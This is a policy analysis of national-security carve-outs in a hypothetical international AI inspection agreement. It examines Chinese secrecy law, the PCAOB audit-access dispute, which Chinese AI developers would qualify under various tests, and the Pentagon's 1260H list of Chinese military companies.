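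A *chip inventory* for one commercial site would probably raise the fewest objections, because it contains no model weights or users' data and inspectors could check it by counting the chips. An inventory covering more sites would be more difficult because of the rule on combined data. A national inventory could also show how much computing the PLA could requisition in a war, so officials could reasonably argue that it bears on national security.

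Chinese secrecy law might hinder staff interviews most, although spoken answers arguably aren't data until somebody records them. Employees with access to state secrets need approval to leave the country, which complicates interviews abroad, and their duty of secrecy continues after they leave the job. The Counter-Espionage Law could still apply to employees without such access. Because answering too freely risks prosecution, employees have a reason to claim they don't remember, which carries very little risk. Inspectors could expect useful answers only if the government told employees, preferably in writing, what they were free to discuss.

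### Items, systems and sites

These laws let officials classify records, data, equipment and places, but not companies. A firm that holds many state secrets may also have thousands of documents that anybody can read. Under a carve-out tied to state secrets, the chatbot company could withhold its translation job for the PLA but would have to open everything else to inspectors. Such a carve-out would be much narrower than one exempting any firm with a military contract.

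Chinese secrecy law encourages the separation that a narrow carve-out needs. An organisation may not process state secrets on an unclassified computer system, or connect a classified system to the internet without approved protection. It must also protect the whole system at the level of the most secret information on it. If the PLA's documents are secret, the company can't lawfully run the translation job on the machines that serve its public chatbot unless it turns those machines into a classified system. Setting 200 chips apart for the job would be far cheaper. Inspectors could then leave those 200 chips alone and examine the other 59,800.

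For documents in classified research projects and procurement, the rules also require officials to mark the specific secret passages where they can identify them. A company could then cover those passages and show an inspector the rest.

The same laws would support a wide exclusion just as easily. Article 40 prohibits anyone from giving outsiders access, without approval, to military zones and other closed places whose secrecy the state protects. If the authorities designated one of the company's data centres as such a place, inspectors could not enter, however little secret work went on inside. The company could also put its commercial training runs on the classified system, for convenience or to hide them, and the law sets no maximum size for a classified cluster.

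The limit to individual items is therefore real, but Beijing controls how far it goes. Inspectors would also have trouble checking it. They can accept a secret job of 34,000 chip-hours if they can confirm its size. If officials classify the amount of computing along with the content, inspectors could not tell whether it was used for a few translation jobs or a forbidden training run. A treaty would need to require disclosure of the amount of computing even when its purpose is secret.

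### The dispute over Chinese audit firms

Foreign inspectors have overcome a Chinese secrecy claim once, in accountancy. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Orrick (2022) recounts that Chinese authorities refused for more than a decade to let it inspect the auditors of Chinese companies. They argued, among other things, that auditors' working papers, the notes and evidence behind an audit, could contain state secrets. This was plausible for an oil company or a telecoms operator, but the refusal applied to the auditors of every Chinese company listed in America, including companies that sold clothes.

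In 2020, the US Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Accounting Today's *PCAOB gives China a passing grade on inspection access* explains that the act requires the PCAOB to decide each year whether foreign authorities are obstructing its inspections, and that companies face consequences after three years of obstruction (Congress later shortened this to two). The main consequence is that American exchanges must delist them. In December 2021, the PCAOB found that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong.

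China's securities regulator began to soften its position in April 2022, and on 26 August the two sides signed a Statement of Protocol. Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* sets out its main terms. The PCAOB alone would choose which audit firms to examine, and its inspectors would see complete working papers and could directly interview the firms' staff and take their testimony. An AI inspectorate would want fairly similar powers: to choose which data centres to inspect, see unedited logs and talk to engineers.

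PCAOB staff then tested the agreement through on-site inspections and investigations in Hong Kong from September to November 2022, as National Law Review reported, and concluded that the Chinese authorities had not obstructed them. Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022) quotes the three tests the board applied. The board had to be able to select the audits it reviewed, to obtain promptly, keep and use any document it considered relevant, and to work in line with American rules "as interpreted and applied by" the board itself. On 15 December, the board announced that it had complete access and withdrew its finding from the previous year, which reset the countdown to delisting.

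The third test matters most for a carve-out because it made the inspector the judge of whether access was complete. China could still have withheld any working paper as a state secret. But if the board had considered the paper relevant, it could have treated the refusal as obstruction, which would have moved Chinese companies closer to delisting.

The finding concerned access rather than audit quality, and inspectors had already found numerous deficiencies in the audits, according to Vedder Price. It is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that they found these, since inspectors with only superficial access would have been less likely to do so.

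The 2022 inspections cannot show that access has lasted until 2026, because the PCAOB must reassess it every year. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* called the threat of delisting averted "at least for now". The law has since become less favourable to inspections. The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023, so the 2022 inspections did not test it. Winston & Strawn report that enforcement of the state secrets law expanded to Hong Kong in 2024, so the city where the inspectors worked now offers less protection from mainland secrecy rules. However, the 2024 revision of the state secrets law did not forbid such inspection arrangements. Article 37 still lets organisations give state secrets to foreigners under separate state rules, and the State Council's regulations require a review and a confidentiality agreement first.

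### Why China gave way, and why AI may differ

The PCAOB credits the threat of delisting for its access. Its chair, Erica Williams, said in a PCAOB statement (2022) that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The PCAOB's fact sheet (2022) describes access to American capital markets as a privilege that Congress had made conditional. The timing supports the claim, even though a regulator has obvious reasons to flatter the legislature that oversees it. China had not granted full access in more than ten years without such a threat, but it agreed within two years of the new law.

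The 2010 version of China's State Secrets Law was in force both when Beijing refused the inspectors and when it admitted them. By the time it admitted them, the Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, had added another obstacle. Inspections required official permission, but the law left officials free to grant it, and they did so once refusing became damaging.

A similar threat would be harder to arrange for AI. Chinese companies wanted to stay on American exchanges, and the United States could remove them without China's cooperation. An AI agreement might offer access to advanced chips or cloud services in return for inspection, but that would be a weak inducement if China could make enough chips of its own. The United States would also have to be willing to withdraw the benefit. Beijing may also value the AI companies more than it valued overseas share listings.

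An AI laboratory's secrets also differ from those in audit working papers. Working papers describe a company's finances, and although they may mention a military customer, they don't reveal how to build that customer's weapons. Training records could help a rival reproduce a model, and model weights are the product itself. China gave up comparatively little when it let American inspectors read audit files, and it could reasonably refuse them the same access to an AI laboratory even if it were complying with an agreement.

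A company with especially sensitive files could also avoid the audit inspections by leaving the American exchange, as Qihoo 360 had already done for other reasons. The PCAOB would then have no interest in its auditors' papers. This probably made it easier for Beijing to promise complete access to the audit papers of the companies that stayed. An AI agreement could not let the most sensitive developers leave, because inspectors would most want to see them.

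Auditors could bring their papers to Hong Kong, but inspectors have to visit a data centre on site. They would see its cooling, security and neighbouring buildings, and perhaps the names of other customers. The audit case is good evidence that China can narrow a sweeping secrecy claim if the incentive is strong enough, but only weak evidence that it would open a site shared with the PLA.

### What a treaty could change

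Domestic secrecy law binds Chinese officials and companies, but the Chinese state can change it or grant exceptions. The government can declassify a record by deciding to publish it, or can show it to inspectors under a confidentiality agreement. The Data Security Law provides for requests for data under treaties, and the legislature could amend either law when it ratifies an agreement. China admits nuclear and chemical inspectors under existing treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its domestic law to excuse failing to perform a treaty.

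That principle helps only if the treaty creates a duty to disclose. If the agreement exempts whatever national law makes secret, a Chinese official who classifies a log after the inspectors ask for it breaks neither Chinese law nor the treaty. Drafters could avoid this by exempting only material that officials had classified before the request, and by requiring those officials to register its existence in advance.

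China would also need to turn its promise into domestic rules. A treaty alone would do little to reassure an engineer who could go to prison under the Counter-Espionage Law for answering an inspector's question. The engineer would need an exemption from prosecution that Chinese police and courts recognised.

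## How many Chinese AI developers would qualify under narrow and wide tests

Chinese secrecy law governs which records and machines officials may withhold, but an agreement would also have to settle which developers could claim the carve-out at all. Depending on the wording, almost none of China's leading AI developers might qualify, or all of them. Six possible qualifying tests cover most of the range, from narrow to wide:

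1. *Ownership*: the armed forces or a state defence conglomerate, such as CETC, own the developer.
2. *Clearance*: the developer holds a weapons research licence or a secrecy qualification for classified work.
3. *Repeat supply*: the developer has won at least two PLA contracts.
4. *Any contract*: the developer has won at least one.
5. *Affiliation*: the developer has taken money from a fusion fund, has premises in a fusion zone, or has ties to a ministry with defence duties, such as MIIT.
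6. *Availability*: the developer has technology that the state could call upon.

A firm that passes a narrower test won't always pass the wider ones, since it can win a contract or hold a clearance without having the other. The invented chatbot company, which did one week of translation work for the PLA, would pass the any-contract and availability tests, and probably the affiliation test too, because MIIT regulates its business. It would fail the repeat-supply test until it won a second contract.

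Even a test that sounds exact leaves room for argument. Drafters would have to decide whether a contract that ended years ago still counts, whether a subsidiary's contract qualifies its parent, and how to treat companies that sell only to the PLA's suppliers. American export controls already reach some of these companies. In March 2025, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted 12 organisations for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military-industrial complex. If a carve-out reached as far, a developer could qualify because of its customers' military ties.

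### Who sells AI to the PLA

The best public figures come from the Georgetown procurement study, for which McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They searched for AI keywords, had a language model check each notice against a definition, and read the notices themselves where the two methods disagreed. They found 3,789 organisations that had bid for at least one contract and 1,560 that had won at least one.

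Only 338 organisations won two or more contracts, and only 174 won three or more. Requiring a second contract would exclude nearly four-fifths of the suppliers that pass the any-contract test. Of the 338 repeat suppliers, 243 were nontraditional vendors (companies that report no state ownership), 55 were universities or research institutes, and 40 were state-owned enterprises. An ownership test would cover at most those 40 enterprises, plus any universities that the armed forces run.

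The work is fairly concentrated, with 25 organisations winning 23 percent of the contracts. Most of the top suppliers have served the PLA for decades. CETC won 90 contracts. The Seven Sons of National Defence won 114 between them, including 33 for Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, worth $19.8 million. The narrow tests would cover many of these organisations, and few people would be surprised to see a national security exclusion apply to them.

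Most of the contracts were small. The average was worth $747,340 for a state-owned enterprise, $170,048 for a nontraditional vendor and $161,438 for a research institution. If a nontraditional vendor spent an entire average contract on renting AI chips, at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, it would get about 85,000 chip-hours, which the chatbot company's 60,000 chips supply in about 85 minutes. Contracts with a published value totaled $535.5 million over the two years. At the same price, that would rent about as much computing as the company's chips supply in six months.

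This comparison is rough, and the true total is certainly higher. About a quarter of the notices give no price, some notices from early 2023 are missing, and the PLA has its own computers. Most importantly, the study includes no classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues say it "almost certainly underestimates" the PLA's AI purchases and that the sample may not be representative. If the most sensitive jobs are also the largest, which is plausible, the public notices would miss a larger share of the computing than of the contracts.

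The study's broad definition of AI pushes the count up, because it includes autonomous vehicles, virtual reality, data collection and hardware that might be used to run AI. Chengdu JOUAV Automation, one of the most successful nontraditional vendors, won 12 contracts, most of them for drones and related equipment. JOUAV would easily pass the repeat-supply test, but inspectors looking for large training runs would have little reason to visit it.

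The same is probably true of most private suppliers. Of the 243 nontraditional vendors that won repeat contracts, 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital (the money shareholders have committed to invest). Registered capital is an imperfect measure of size, as the study acknowledges, but companies of this kind are unlikely to own thousands of advanced chips. An agreement could exempt all of them and leave very little computing unmonitored. The breadth of a carve-out depends much more on whether a dozen or so large developers qualify.

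The PLA could qualify 14 leading developers under the any-contract test by awarding each of them one contract, which would cost about $2.4 million in total at the average price for a nontraditional vendor. A second contract for each would cost the same again and satisfy the repeat-supply test. The repeat-supply test would then be no stricter than the any-contract test, and neither would exclude a developer that Beijing wanted to protect. Negotiators could count only contracts signed before the talks began, but China could reasonably object that a developer that took on real military work later would have no protection for that work.

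### What the PLA asks for

Award notices name suppliers but often give little detail about the product. Requests for proposals, which the PLA publishes before it picks a supplier, describe what it wants in more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to produce and detect deepfakes.

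None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests to Probasco and colleagues that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. They also think the unusually detailed wording is meant to attract commercial companies that have not worked for the PLA before. If so, the number of developers with at least one contract will probably grow, even if few become important military suppliers.

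The requests are poor evidence for deciding who qualifies. They show demand, but a request might attract no acceptable bid. The study doesn't count them by technique or task because many are too vague to classify. The requests have also disappeared from the internet, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive. An inspectorate might therefore be unable to check a Chinese claim against the public record, and would then need China to hand over the contract itself.

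### Military use of a model and a contract with its developer

The PLA's interest in DeepSeek is well documented. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its models, so anyone, including the PLA, can download and run them without asking the company. The PLA can therefore use a DeepSeek model even if DeepSeek has no military contract. Under a carelessly written qualifying test, PLA use of a model would count the same as a military contract with its developer.

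*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. This is a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts, but they were mainly integrators, which build systems around another company's model. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a hardware company that is eligible for classified work and builds its machines mostly around Huawei processors. It would pass the clearance test and probably the repeat-supply test, but its contracts do not show that DeepSeek would pass either test.

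The PLA often wants to run these models on its own machines. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a joint report by two US House committees in November 2026 described several requests of this kind. In October 2024, the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. A later request named DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, and required them to work on an internal network with no internet connection. If the PLA downloads a model and runs it this way, it does not use the developer's data centres, and the developer may not know about it.

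American companies use the same models in the same way. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States, and Airbnb and DoorDash said they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. With that many, Alibaba could hardly keep track of everyone who uses them.

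A test based on military use alone would also produce odd results, such as classifying OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers to the PLA. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA was very likely using models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Chinese models, for intelligence work. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026) found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

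It is less clear whether a developer qualifies when it helps an integrator. Adapting a model for a command system may require the developer's engineers and perhaps its chips, yet the PLA's award notice would name only the integrator. New licences for some Chinese models also require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the joint report. An integrator might therefore have a contract with the developer to which the PLA is not a party. Negotiators would need to decide whether such a subcontract counts under an any-contract test.

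A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and that this support went "above and beyond open-source access", the Taipei Times (2025) reported in June. The official also said that procurement records of the PLA and its affiliates mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, but Reuters could not verify those records. A later Reuters review, published in the Taipei Times (2025) in October, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Qwen. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about military uses of its AI.

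The 150 mentions in tenders don't show that DeepSeek has any contract, since its model is free. The claim that it provided services to research institutions matters more because, if true, DeepSeek would probably pass the any-contract test, or even the repeat-supply test. But that claim comes from an anonymous official who named no institution and cited no contract.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick distinguish between the PLA getting civilian AI through contracts with nontraditional vendors and getting it by adopting open models. They found requests for DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek models, among others, but a request that names a model doesn't show which company supplied it.

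In one of their examples, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research that used a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. Running constantly for 90 days, those chips would provide about 35,000 chip-hours, roughly as much as the chatbot company's translation job. In another, from July 2024, a PLA unit wanted 10 million core-hours on an outside supercomputer (a core is one of the many processing units inside an ordinary processor), from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. A company that hosted such work would have military computing, which a carve-out is meant to protect, in its own data centre.

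### Fourteen developers

The six tests can be applied to a fixed panel of 14 leading developers. Five are large technology companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei), and four are younger companies that build language models (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax). Two are older AI companies, iFlytek in speech recognition and SenseTime in computer vision. The other three are research bodies (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University).

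Tsinghua has the clearest record of military work. According to McFaul and colleagues, it won seven AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, including one for software that generates virtual targets to test drones. It also has cooperation agreements with two state-owned missile makers. It would still fail the ownership test because the Ministry of Education supervises it.

Whether iFlytek qualifies depends on what counts as one company. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor, for products such as a speech processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. iFlytek easily passes the repeat-supply test if the treaty treats firms under common control as one company, but it may not pass if the treaty requires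 a formal shareholding.

The allegations against Alibaba are more serious than the public evidence so far. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused the company of giving the government and the PLA customer data and "different AI-related services", as quoted in Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025). Alibaba called the claims "completely false" in a statement carried by Reuters' *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*, and pointed out that the newspaper could not verify them. If the memo is accurate about the AI services, Alibaba may well have a contract, but the PLA's requests for Qwen do not establish one.

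The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025). The department said Zhipu had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research, according to BusinessWorld. In a statement translated by Geopolitechs, Zhipu said that the decision lacked a "factual basis" and that it strongly opposed the listing.

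The House committees later reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. IANS reported that the committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of contact with Zhipu, but did not say what was discussed. Repeated visits by an intelligence unit make some kind of working relationship more likely, but they don't show that Zhipu had a contract with the unit.

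Huawei's case differs because it sells hardware as well as developing models. The Reuters review in the Taipei Times found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei's AI chips. Chips can't be downloaded, so someone must have bought them, but the buyer may have been a contractor such as 100 Trust. Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips.

The table shows the narrowest test each developer would pass on the public evidence. It leaves out clearance, which outsiders can rarely check. A dash means the cited reports quote no response from that organisation.

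| Developer | Public evidence of a military tie | Response | Narrowest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Seven PLA contracts for AI | — | Repeat supply |
| iFlytek | 20 contracts won by its former subsidiary | — | Repeat supply, if common control counts |
| DeepSeek | US official alleges services to PLA research institutions; PLA requests name its models | Did not respond | Any contract, if the allegation is true |
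| Alibaba | White House memo alleges AI services to the PLA; PLA requests name Qwen | "Completely false" | Any contract, if the allegation is true |
| Huawei | PLA affiliates use its chips | Declined to comment | Any contract, if sales through contractors count |
| Zhipu | US alleges help with military modernisation; visits from a PLA unit; a PLA request names GLM | No "factual basis" for the US listing | Affiliation |
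| Baidu | Joint laboratory with CETC | — | Affiliation |
| Moonshot, MiniMax | A PLA request names their models | — | Affiliation, if MIIT regulation counts |
| Tencent, ByteDance, SenseTime | No contract established | — | Affiliation, if MIIT regulation counts |
| Beijing and Shanghai institutes | No contract established | — | Availability, and probably affiliation |

Probably none of the 14 developers would pass the ownership test. One passes the repeat-supply test on published evidence, or two if iFlytek counts. Up to five would pass the any-contract test, but three of those cases depend on unproven allegations or on how the treaty treats sales through contractors.

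These numbers are low partly because so little is public. McFaul and colleagues name only some of the 1,560 winners, so Tencent and SenseTime may have won contracts even though neither is mentioned. They also credit a subsidiary's contracts to its parent only where the subsidiary names the parent on its website. A large company with dozens of affiliates could easily have more contracts than anyone has attributed to it.

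Clearance is the hardest test for outsiders to apply because they have to rely on what companies choose to advertise, while the Chinese authorities that grant licences know exactly who holds them. Tsinghua is a natural candidate, since many Chinese universities hold these licences. iFlytek might qualify through its former subsidiary. Under this test, China could add developers to the carve-out by granting more licences.

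Many more developers could qualify under a wide affiliation test than a narrow one. A test that covered only money from a dedicated fusion fund or an address in a fusion zone might admit few of the panel's 11 companies. But MIIT regulates the industry in which all 11 work, and the Pentagon has already cited affiliation with MIIT in naming Alibaba as a company that aids the Chinese military, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026) reports that Baidu is on the same list. State money would be an even easier basis for a claim if the treaty didn't limit it to fusion funds. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are covering heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

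All 14 would pass the availability test, because the mobilisation law applies to every company and university in China.

A carve-out that benefited companies with military ties would also give them a reason to withdraw their denials of those ties. A review body could then receive more documentary proof of the ties than American investigators have published.

### How much computing each unit would hide

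The amount of computing a carve-out hides depends on both how many developers qualify and whether it excludes whole firms or only their military workloads. Suppose a country has ten developers with equal amounts of computing, and eight of them use 5 percent of theirs for military work. Excluding whole firms would hide 80 percent of national capacity, while excluding only military workloads would hide 4 percent (5 percent of 80 percent).

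A test that excludes whole clusters falls between the narrow and wide tests. If each of the eight developers keeps its military work in one of four equal clusters, excluding those clusters hides a quarter of each developer's computing, or 20 percent of the national total. Developers could reduce that share by building smaller clusters for military jobs, which Chinese secrecy law already encourages for classified work.

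In this example, the choice of unit matters more than the choice of test. If all ten developers had military work and the agreement excluded only their military workloads, it would hide 5 percent of national capacity. If only one developer qualified under a very strict test but the agreement excluded the whole firm, it would hide 10 percent. Negotiators who focused only on narrowing the test could therefore leave more capacity hidden.

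A workload exclusion would also make disputes about open models matter less. Suppose Beijing argued that DeepSeek qualified because the PLA runs its models on an isolated military network. Under a firm-wide exclusion, inspectors would lose access to all of DeepSeek's data centres, even if no military work took place there. Under a workload exclusion, they would keep that access even if Beijing won the argument, because the military work would be on the PLA's network.

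The example unrealistically assumes that developers are equal in size, and dropping that assumption mostly makes firm-wide exclusions look worse. If one developer owned half of the country's AI chips, a firm-wide exclusion could hide half of national capacity because of one small PLA contract. Under a workload exclusion, the developer's size would matter only if the military job was also large.

The 5 percent is invented too, and no public source gives the real figure for any developer on the panel. The small contracts in the Georgetown study suggest that it is lower for most commercial developers, at least for unclassified work. It could still rise if an agreement let developers avoid inspection by doing or claiming military work. If each of the eight developers labelled half of its computing as military, the workload exclusion would hide 40 percent of national capacity instead of 4 percent.

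Even a 4 percent exclusion may be too large if a country has enough chips. Suppose the ten developers own two million chips in total. The excluded share would be 80,000 chips, or 10,000 at each of the eight firms with military work. That could be enough for any one of those firms to carry out a forbidden training run within its lawful exclusion. To prevent this, the agreement would need to limit the size of each excluded workload as well as the percentage of chips excluded.

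## The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies as an example of a wide test

American law already has a test close to the affiliation test. Section 1260H of a defence act passed in 2021 requires the US Defense Department to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company can be put on this 1260H list without having sold anything to the PLA. Congress created the list to guide purchasing and warn the public, not to help inspectors, but it is good evidence of what happens when officials apply a wide test to real companies.

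### Two routes onto the list

To be listed, a company must do some kind of commercial business and meet one of two definitions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes the first in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling on a listed drug-research company. It covers companies that certain Chinese bodies own or control, companies "affiliated with" those bodies, and companies that act as their agents. The bodies include the PLA, the police, the Ministry of State Security, MIIT, SASTIND, and SASAC, the commission that manages the central government's stakes in state-owned enterprises.

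Most of the test's breadth comes from the word "affiliated", which the statute defines as "in close formal or informal association". An association can meet that definition even if it involves no shares, contract or military purpose.

The second definition covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. A company can qualify by knowingly receiving state help through programmes linked to military-industrial planning, having premises in a fusion zone, or holding a military production licence. It can also qualify through affiliation with MIIT, SASAC, SASTIND, the security ministry or the PLA. One relationship with MIIT can therefore satisfy both definitions.

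Congress has widened the law since 1998, when it mainly covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled. It added companies linked to Chinese ministries in 2004 and fusion contributors in 2021. The second definition already covered affiliation with MIIT at that point, as the wording quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) shows. In December 2024, Congress added affiliation to the first definition too, along with more Chinese bodies. If an AI agreement exempted whatever one party's statute defined as military, that party's legislature could widen the carve-out in the same way without the other parties' consent.

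### The June 2026 list

The latest list came out on 10 June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*. It names 188 entities, but more than half are subsidiaries of larger listed groups, such as the state aircraft maker AVIC, so the number of separate companies is closer to 80. Since the 2024 amendment, the Pentagon has had to publish a justification for each one, and most are only a sentence or two long.

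The notice gives the same justification for listing Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime. It describes each as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, and as a fusion contributor because it is affiliated with MIIT. It doesn't mention a PLA contract, a military product or even Baidu's joint laboratory with CETC, and it doesn't explain what the affiliations consist of.

The table compares these grounds with those for some other companies on the list.

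| Company | Affiliations cited | Other grounds cited |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | SASAC (indirect), MIIT | None |
| Huawei | SASAC (indirect), MIIT (direct) | None |
| Tencent | PLA (indirect) | None |
| Unitree | SASAC (indirect) | Indirect SASAC ownership; "Little Giant" status |
| Autel Robotics | None | "Little Giant" status |
| BYD | SASAC, MIIT | Fusion zone |
| JOUAV | MIIT and PLA (both direct) | "Little Giant" status; fusion zone |
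| Geosun | SASAC, SASTIND and PLA (all indirect) | Military production licence |

The Pentagon cites MIIT's "Little Giant" label for small firms as proof that about a dozen companies knowingly received help linked to military-industrial planning. The label is the only ground for listing Autel Robotics, a drone maker. JA Solar, a solar panel maker, is listed for this label and a similar one, "Single Champion". Companies have good commercial reasons to want either label, and neither requires them to do anything for the armed forces.

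Fusion zones matter less. The notice cites them for six companies, always together with some other ground.

Direct ties to the PLA are more serious, but the published reasons are often too short to show how serious the ties are. JOUAV, the drone maker that the Georgetown study found had won 12 PLA contracts, is a clear case. The notice also says that TP-Link, best known for home internet routers, is directly affiliated with the PLA, but gives no details. It justifies listing Tencent with a single sentence about indirect affiliation.

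Only five of the panel's 14 AI developers are on the list: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime and Tencent. The two with the best-documented contracts, Tsinghua and iFlytek, are missing. Tsinghua might fall outside the law because it is a university, and DeepSeek or Zhipu might be missing because the law covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The list is a poor guide to who does military work, because it leaves out known suppliers and includes companies whose stated grounds for listing involve no military work.

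### Who could escape a ground as wide as MIIT affiliation

MIIT appears in the justifications for more than 30 of the roughly 80 companies. If being regulated by the ministry counts as affiliation, all 11 of the panel's companies would count as affiliated.

The statute refers to "close" association, which should require more than a permit. But even under that stricter reading, an award, a research grant or a seat on one of the ministry's committees would probably be enough. A large AI developer would have trouble avoiding all of these for long. A small start-up that has taken no public money and won no prizes is the most likely to fall outside the test, but inspectors would seldom be interested in such a company.

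The three research bodies don't report to MIIT, but the Pentagon has counted indirect links. In WuXi's case, it treated Peking University and four other universities as supervised by SASTIND, and studies at their hospitals as links between SASTIND and WuXi. By that method, a joint paper with one of those universities might be enough to establish a link.

James Tysse, a lawyer for the listed sensor maker Hesai, told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that the government's reading of the law would cover essentially any technology company operating in China, including American ones. As Hesai's lawyer, Tysse had reason to make the law sound alarming, but the appeal judges seem to have shared some of his concern. They raised serious questions about the broad interpretation at a hearing in March, according to Foretek (2026), in *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties*.

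When the Pentagon listed the drone maker DJI, it cited the company's status as a National Enterprise Technology Center. A news article in the Pentagon's evidence said that 1,636 organisations held that status, and DJI claimed that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were among the holders. The appeal court rejected DJI's complaint of unequal treatment because the Pentagon had never considered those companies and had no duty to search for every similar case. The court didn't decide whether they would qualify for the list.

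A 1260H listing also applies to an entire company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that WuXi's designation attaches to the company rather than to a facility, product line or contract. A carve-out on this model would exclude whole companies under a very wide test.

### How much evidence the courts have required

The phone maker Xiaomi won an early case in March 2021 over its listing under the 1998 law. The judge criticised factual errors that did "not inspire confidence" in how carefully the Pentagon had worked. Xiaomi and the chip-equipment maker AMEC both got the label removed by suing, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency.

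Companies were then less successful for a while. Hesai and DJI both lost at trial in 2025, but three rulings within two weeks in August 2026 were at least partly in companies' favor.

WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction on 7 August that suspended its listing while the case continued. The Pentagon's first ground for the listing was that SASAC owned part of WuXi through a fund connected to AVIC. Officials had read a web post to mean that the fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi, when WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. By WuXi's calculation, the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company.

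The other two grounds were indirect affiliation with SASTIND and with the PLA, based on drug studies at hospitals. The Pentagon said WuXi had received approval for the studies and conducted them with the hospitals. But the Pentagon's source listed WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory, and the applicants were mostly global drug companies. The University of Michigan was the applicant for one of the studies listed. Judge James Boasberg pointed out that the Pentagon's logic would make the university a Chinese military company as well.

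Boasberg found that the Pentagon had described WuXi's ties wrongly and had not explained why they amounted to a close association. He didn't rule that the ties were too weak, and the Pentagon can list WuXi again if it gives accurate reasons.

Boasberg also questioned whether the statute allows "indirect" affiliation at all, since the words "directly or indirectly" seem to apply only to ownership and control, but he left this undecided. If a higher court adopted that reading, Tencent's only stated ground and the SASAC ground for Alibaba and Baidu would disappear. The MIIT ground for Alibaba and Baidu would survive, because the notice doesn't describe it as indirect.

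DJI's appeal shows that little evidence can be enough if the Pentagon describes it correctly. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court applied the usual American standard for reviewing an agency's findings, which requires evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". The Pentagon had to show that DJI was receiving state assistance. It relied mainly on the news article, which said that National Enterprise Technology Centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. The article did not show that DJI had received a particular subsidy through that status, but the judges thought it reasonable to infer that it had.

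DJI did win on another point. The Pentagon had also found that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, but had blacked out its entire explanation as classified. The trial judge upheld this finding without reading the explanation, relying on other parts of the record. The appeal court sent the issue back.

It also left open whether the law requires a separate finding of contribution, because both sides had assumed that it does. If the law does not require one, the test is much broader, and the Pentagon could list a company purely because it rents an office in a fusion zone.

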